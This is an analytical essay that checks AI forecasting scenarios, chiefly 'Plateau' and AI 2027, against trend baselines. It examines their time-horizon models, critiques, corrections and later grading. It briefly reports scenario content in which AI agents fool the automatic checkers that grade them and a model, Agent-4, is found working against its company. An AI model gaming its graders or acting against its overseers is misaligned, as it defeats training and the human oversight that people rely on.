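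Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* starts from the same premise about AI but has the opposite ending. Two scenarios can share all their stated trend breaks and still diverge, as these two do over who spends the gains.

### A plateau

A scenario in which progress stops is harder to test, because most of its claims are about things that do not happen. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, included one, "Plateau", in its 2025 set of scenarios. In its summary, models get smarter by 2026 but still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks. A "data wall" limits progress, and AI agents learn to fool the automatic checkers that grade them in training instead of mastering the tasks. American investment stalls, and Europe builds on open models. By 2027 the frontier has moved to smaller, cheaper models that run locally.

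The scenario set starts from METR's finding that time horizons had doubled every seven months, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that progress could plateau if compute, data, algorithms, capital or system design reaches a limit. "Plateau" states its main trend break by specifying which limits progress reaches. The problem it describes with automatic checkers is a well-chosen cause, since developers rely on them to train reasoning models, but it is more convincing for work that is hard to grade, such as research plans, than for mathematics.

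A reader can't apply the growth tests to the summary because it gives no numbers for capability, and "basic reasoning" could mean almost anything. The OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario is easier to check because it sets a numerical ceiling.

Two breaks in "Plateau" are less visible. Better algorithms let models do the same work for less money, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model they also raise the best capability. A scenario in which small models keep getting cheaper while the best ones stand still therefore needs a reason why better algorithms no longer improve the best models. The data wall might be the reason, if developers can copy what large models know into small ones but have nothing new to teach the large ones. The scenario would need to include this explanation, which also implies that the small models stop improving once they catch up.

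The other concerns funding for open models. In the scenario, Europe gains from these models while American investment stalls, but companies such as Meta, which have released many of them, fund them from the same budgets that stall. The scenario therefore requires either that Chinese developers keep releasing open models or that European governments pay to train them, and each is a separate departure with its own probability.

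The scenario's timing has not held up, because investment stalls in it by 2026 and the largest American data-centre companies planned to spend far more that year. The missed date doesn't discredit the exercise, since the Centre for Future Generations drew on Shell's energy scenarios and the pathways that climate researchers adopted after RCP8.5, both of which explore possibilities. A plateau could still begin in 2028, when capital spending will probably have to slow. If the story restarted there, the companies' finances would be a better-supported cause than the data wall. But slower spending would only lower the growth rate, so a true plateau would still need the data wall or the failing checkers as well.

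## AI 2027 checked against its baselines

*AI 2027* is a good scenario to test in full because it gives many dates and numbers, and the AI Futures Project published the models behind many of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean released it in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI models to help build the next. In March 2027 its Agent-3 becomes a "superhuman coder", which does the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that it is working against the company. The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China and by December 2027 has a superintelligence, which is far better than people at every kind of thinking. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and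 humans stay in control.

### How the authors wrote it

Unlike Citrini Research, the authors tried to predict what would happen. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, had written a rougher scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, in which he correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

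For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 relies heavily on "extrapolating straight lines" for compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From the start of 2027 it bends the lines upwards, because by then AI would be speeding up AI research. A box in the middle of the story explains this change and warns that everything after it is much less certain. AI 2027 therefore declares one large departure from the trends, with a date and a cause, which is more than most scenarios do.

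Dean's compute projections went straight into the story, but the authors later said they used their models of when superhuman coders would arrive, and of what would follow, mostly as a sanity check. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The dates therefore came before the curves that support them. This made it easier for the authors to choose a curve to suit the story, though it doesn't make the curves wrong.

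In November 2025 the authors added a note near the top of the page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The April 2025 timelines supplement had already given Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder as 2030.

### The numbers against the trends of April 2025

The figures below come from the scenario, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), and Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). The growth rates are calculated from those figures.

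| Quantity | In the scenario or its supplements | Known in April 2025 | Implied growth | Did the authors declare a departure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 2 × 10²⁸ operations by March 2027 | up 4- to 5-fold a year | 4.5-fold a year since GPT-4 | none needed |
| World stock of AI chips | 10 times as large in December 2027 as in March 2025 | about doubled in 2024 | 2.3-fold a year | none needed |
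| Leading company's share of that stock | 20 percent in 2027 | about 5 percent at the end of 2024 | fourfold in three years | in the compute supplement |
| Leading company's revenue | $35 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2027 | $1 billion in 2023, $4 billion in 2024 | about 3.3-fold a year | none needed |
| 80 percent time horizon | years of work by March 2027 | 15 minutes, doubling every 7 months since 2019 or about every 4 since 2024 | a doubling every 1.7 months | yes, as "if the trend continues to speed up" |
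| AI R&D multiplier | 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027, 50 in September 2027 | no series, only guesses | 12-fold in six months | yes for 2027, no for 2026 |
| Public attachment to AI | 10 percent of Americans call an AI "a close friend" in July 2027 | no established series | unknown | no |
| Political events | China nationalises AI research in mid-2026 and steals Agent-2 in February 2027 | no series | none | told as events |

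AI 2027's projections for money and chips are close to trend. Dean projects that growth in the leading company's compute spending will slow. He has that spending rise from $6 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027, or about 2.6-fold a year. He writes that OpenAI's spending rose 11- to 22-fold a year from 2022 to 2024, but his figures give that increase for the two years together, or 3.3- to 4.6-fold a year.

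The scenario's 2026 dashboard lists global AI capital expenditure of $1 trillion, which is easy to misread as spending for the year. It is defined there as the cost of owning all the chips in use. Dean's figure for spending during 2026 is $600 billion. OpenBrain's 2026 revenue is $35 billion in the story and $45 billion in Dean's table, a gap too small to affect the plot.

The revenue row also shows that a number can follow its trend and still depend on an event that departs from trend. Dean expects revenue to keep more than tripling because customers will pay for AI "remote workers". He warns in his summary that the cost and revenue sections depend far more on the story's rapid progress than the chip supply sections do, although he labels the revenue section an informed forecast. A reader who rejects Agent-3 should therefore also reject the $140 billion revenue forecast.

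Dean's projection of OpenBrain's share has held up so far. He expected the leading company to have 9 percent of the world's AI compute while training Agent-1, the equivalent of about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic probably had more than one million and OpenAI significantly more.

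The time horizon is the number in the scenario that departs from its trend. A horizon of "years" means at least two work years, or 4,000 hours, which is 14 doublings from 15 minutes. The horizon in March 2027 would be under 3 hours if it doubled every 7 months, and 16 hours if it doubled every 4 months. Using the error band borrowed from older technologies, the scenario is above the seven-month trend by almost five times the typical error. It is still eight doublings above the faster trend, though a trend with barely a year of data needs a much wider band.

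### Inside the timelines model

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic count an AI as a superhuman coder only if a company can use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They forecast its arrival in two ways, the simpler of which extends METR's time horizons in six steps.

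1. Start from METR's 80 percent horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median is 1.5 work months. Lifland's is 10 work years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, because real projects are messier than METR's tasks.
3. Choose a first doubling time. Their median is 4.5 months, between METR's 7 months for the data since 2019 and 3.5 months for the data since 2024.
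4. Choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gives 45 percent to constant doublings, 45 percent to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time, and 10 percent to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures are 50, 40 and 10.
5. Add about 4 months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtract about 1 because companies have better models internally than they release.
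6. Shorten the whole wait, because AI will already be speeding up research along the way.

A program repeats these steps many times with values drawn at random from each range. Using only the medians, and stopping before the last step, gives these dates:

| Curve | Lifland's threshold | Jurkovic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doublings | mid-2031 | early 2029 |
| Each doubling 10 percent shorter | mid-2028 | November 2027 |

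None of these dates is as early as March 2027, yet Lifland's published median for this method was August 2027. Random draws explain part of the difference, since some simulations start with much faster doublings, but much of it comes from the last step. Readers who argued only about the shape of the curve could easily miss this. Likewise, with the median values, the superexponential curve reaches only about 38 hours in March 2027, so reaching the scenario's horizon of years by then also requires a speedup from AI research or a much faster start.

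The other method begins with RE-Bench, the set of research programming tasks. A logistic curve fitted to the best scores reaches the level of the best humans in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then list what would still separate such a model from a superhuman coder, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback, and estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace. Lifland's medians for these gaps add up to about 42 months, which the forecasting model then shortens to account for AI's help with research.

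Lifland trusts this method more, and it gave him a median of December 2028. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same method with wider gaps and got 2032. Nearly all the gap sizes are judgements. For instance, Lifland got his range for the "working without feedback" gap by multiplying several rough guesses. This reliance on intuition is acknowledged in the supplement's December 2025 disclaimer.

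### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The scenario needs a second fast stretch, from March to December 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need for each step with no AI help and no extra compute, and then how much AI would speed them up. A superhuman coder might write code 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and choose the next ones, so Kokotajlo and Lifland set the research speedup at 5 times.

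If the multiplier rises exponentially from $a$ to $b$ while researchers do work that would have taken people $L$ years, the step takes

$T = L\,\frac{1/a - 1/b}{\ln(b/a)}$

From the superhuman coder to an AI better than any human researcher, $L$ is 4 years and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, which gives about 5 months. The next step, to a research AI far better than that one, would take people 19 years but takes under 4 months as the multiplier rises to 250. Superintelligence would take people another 95 years but takes about 2 months as the multiplier reaches 2,000. The total is about ten months, close to the nine months in the story.

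The ranges behind these medians are very wide, and the 95 years could be 2.4 years or a million. When Kokotajlo and Lifland simulated the whole range, their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story, and their 80 percent interval ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Someone who read only the story would not learn that it reaches superintelligence sooner than their median, even assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027.

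### titotal's critique

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the timelines model and its code. Its sharpest objection is to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal reported that when a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the program's most common forecast for the arrival of superhuman coders was still around the middle of 2026.

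The formula shows why. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings, but the last ones take so little time that the forecast reaches Lifland's threshold of 10 work years only 8 months later. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the doubling time and the 10 percent by which each successive doubling shortens. titotal was surprised that the original model gave the 10 percent no uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers.

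Lifland and Jurkovic defended the curve partly by arguing that, at least for people, longer tasks get easier to add. If each doubling is a 10 percent smaller step than the last, the step from one-month to two-month tasks would be about 40 percent smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this even for humans, and doubted it more for AI models, which have many more examples of short tasks to learn from. METR had itself suggested that the recent speed-up in its data might be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents. Another argument for the curve was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal thought this supported the opposite conclusion, because shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

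titotal also complained that the write-up misrepresented parts of the code. The authors have confirmed a serious mismatch in the last step of the model. Suppose the multiplier is 1.1 now and will be 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the method they described gives 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. AI was therefore helping too much too early in every simulation.

titotal also drew several other curves through METR's data. These curves fitted the past well but gave very different forecasts. titotal proposed no replacement model, and advised people to make plans that would still work under extreme uncertainty.

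### What the authors conceded

The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reported that fixing the bug alone moved the median by about 9 months. Johnson's suggestions had already led Lifland to revise the model in May 2025, mainly to allow for software progress getting harder. Together the corrections moved his median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

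They accepted that many curves fit the data, and that they had not tested before publication how well their model reproduced the past. After the bug fix, the superexponential version reproduced the past much better, which they attributed to luck. But they rejected the charge that the model was bad. They think an imperfect model plus intuition is better than intuition alone for people who have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive.

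They still defend the superexponential curve. Lifland now thinks they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45 percent. His main argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, which growth at a constant rate never reaches. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog answered that a superhuman AI needs only a longer horizon than one person could manage in a lifetime. A forty-year career is about 80,000 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.5 months from 15 minutes in March 2025, it would pass that length in early 2032.

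The reader's objection is arithmetically correct, though Lifland's argument may still hold for projects that occupy whole teams for centuries. Even if it does, it shows only that doubling times must shorten at some point, not that they began to shorten in 2025.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the earlier model did, in significant part because the project now expects less help from AI before that point. The project therefore expects a weaker effect from the cause it gave for departing from the trends in 2027, but it remains confident in the curve that critics attacked most.

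### How the scenario has fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress on the measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace from publication onwards, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence around May 2029.

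Two of the scenario's authors graded it, choosing which predictions to score and how to average them. They do not seem to have favored themselves. They explained on the AI Futures Project blog that they had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Correcting this starting estimate lowered their score. In a discussion of an outside review at Second Thoughts, one grader attributed the 17 percent score for AI's help with research mostly to this correction. The same grader noted that revenue was ahead of the scenario, and further ahead than at the time of the grading.

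The graders' average therefore combines series that behaved differently. Revenue has exceeded a forecast that already had it more than tripling every year. Time horizons have also exceeded the authors' median curve. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 4 hours at 80 percent success, which is four doublings from 15 minutes in about a year. The superexponential curve, without any help from AI research, gives just under 2 hours for March 2026. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so part of the gain may come from the new measure.

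AI 2027 requires a time horizon of 4,000 hours by March 2027. To get there from 4 hours in March 2026, the horizon would have to double about every five weeks. The fastest trend METR has fitted doubles every 88.6 days.

The multiplier has been closer to the scenario's schedule. AI 2027 assumes that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 3 doubles the overall speed. If AI's help caused all of the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, the multiplier there would be about 2.8. In the scenario, the multiplier is 2 for the last version of Agent-1 and 3 for Agent-2 in January 2027. Given METR's caveats about its estimate, 2 is a safer reading than 3. Even so, the estimate is the best outside evidence for the scenario so far, and it concerns a part of the model that the authors had revised downward.

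### Which departures did the authors declare?

AI 2027 openly declares the acceleration of 2027 and explains the theft of Agent-2's weights in a detailed box. It also acknowledges making a technical guess that models would stop reasoning in readable text by about April 2027, and says that if this is wrong, the story would be importantly different and more optimistic.

The supplements contain departures that a reader of the story would probably miss. The main one is the shape of the time-horizon curve. The story mentions it in a box, in a clause beginning with "if", but only the timelines supplement gives the 10 percent figure and the odds. The supplements also show that the ending comes earlier than the authors' median, and that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no government or company would deliberately slow AI down and no war or supply failure would interrupt it.

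That assumption matters to the plot. In the story, the public dislikes OpenBrain, rival companies ask for regulation, and the President considers nationalising the company, but none of this slows OpenBrain before October 2027.

Two breaks from trend are harder to find because they fall inside the period of straight-line extrapolation. In the first, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 percent faster in early 2026, although AI 2027 dates the start of major effects to 2027. If algorithms are half of progress, overall progress is 25 percent faster. That is small enough to fall within any error band, but it starts the loop that produces everything later. The second is China's decision to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. AI 2027 gives the General Secretary a motive, but no trend in compute or benchmarks leads to that decision.

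The ending depends more on the theft than on any other political event. Before the theft, the Chinese project is about six months behind OpenBrain. By the autumn of 2027 it is two months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders give this as their reason for not shutting Agent-4 down. Without the theft, the safety team would have a much stronger case. The theft happens in February, but the plot would still work if it happened later, as long as it happened by the autumn.

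AI 2027's own figures allow a rough estimate of how improbable the technical part is. The corrected time-horizon model gave a 30 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, which is 1.7 bits of improbability. The median forecast for the stretch to superintelligence was longer than the nine months in the story, so that step adds more than 1 bit. On the corrected numbers, the racing ending therefore had a probability below 15 percent before counting the theft or any other political event, which is not low for such a detailed story.

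### Does faster progress vindicate the scenario?

If the baseline in April 2025 was the seven-month doubling trend, *AI 2027* departed from it starting in its first year. METR's time horizons then grew much faster than that trend, so *AI 2027* was right to expect faster growth. But the seven-month trend was already out of date, because Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024 and *AI 2027* itself cited METR's faster recent figure. The trend's failure is therefore evidence for the doubling time *AI 2027* chose, but much weaker evidence for the break from trend it assumed.

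The cause of the break was AI speeding up AI research, which cannot explain much of the change in 2024 if AI tools were giving engineers little help in early 2025. Reasoning models are a better explanation for that change. METR's work at Anthropic is more direct evidence about the cause, and it supports a multiplier of 2 or 3. The story's later multipliers of 10 and 50 rest on the assumption that research doesn't run short of compute or ideas first.

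It is still unclear whether time horizons are growing exponentially or superexponentially. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a writer for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thinks that 50 percent time horizons are already growing superexponentially, though the post describes software tasks whose results are easy to check. Four doublings in a year are consistent with a shrinking doubling time, but equally consistent with a constant one of three months.

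The constant line would stay ahead of AI 2027's median curve until the middle of 2027. By March 2028 the line would reach about 1,000 hours and the curve about 10,000. Until then the two are too close to tell apart with METR's data.
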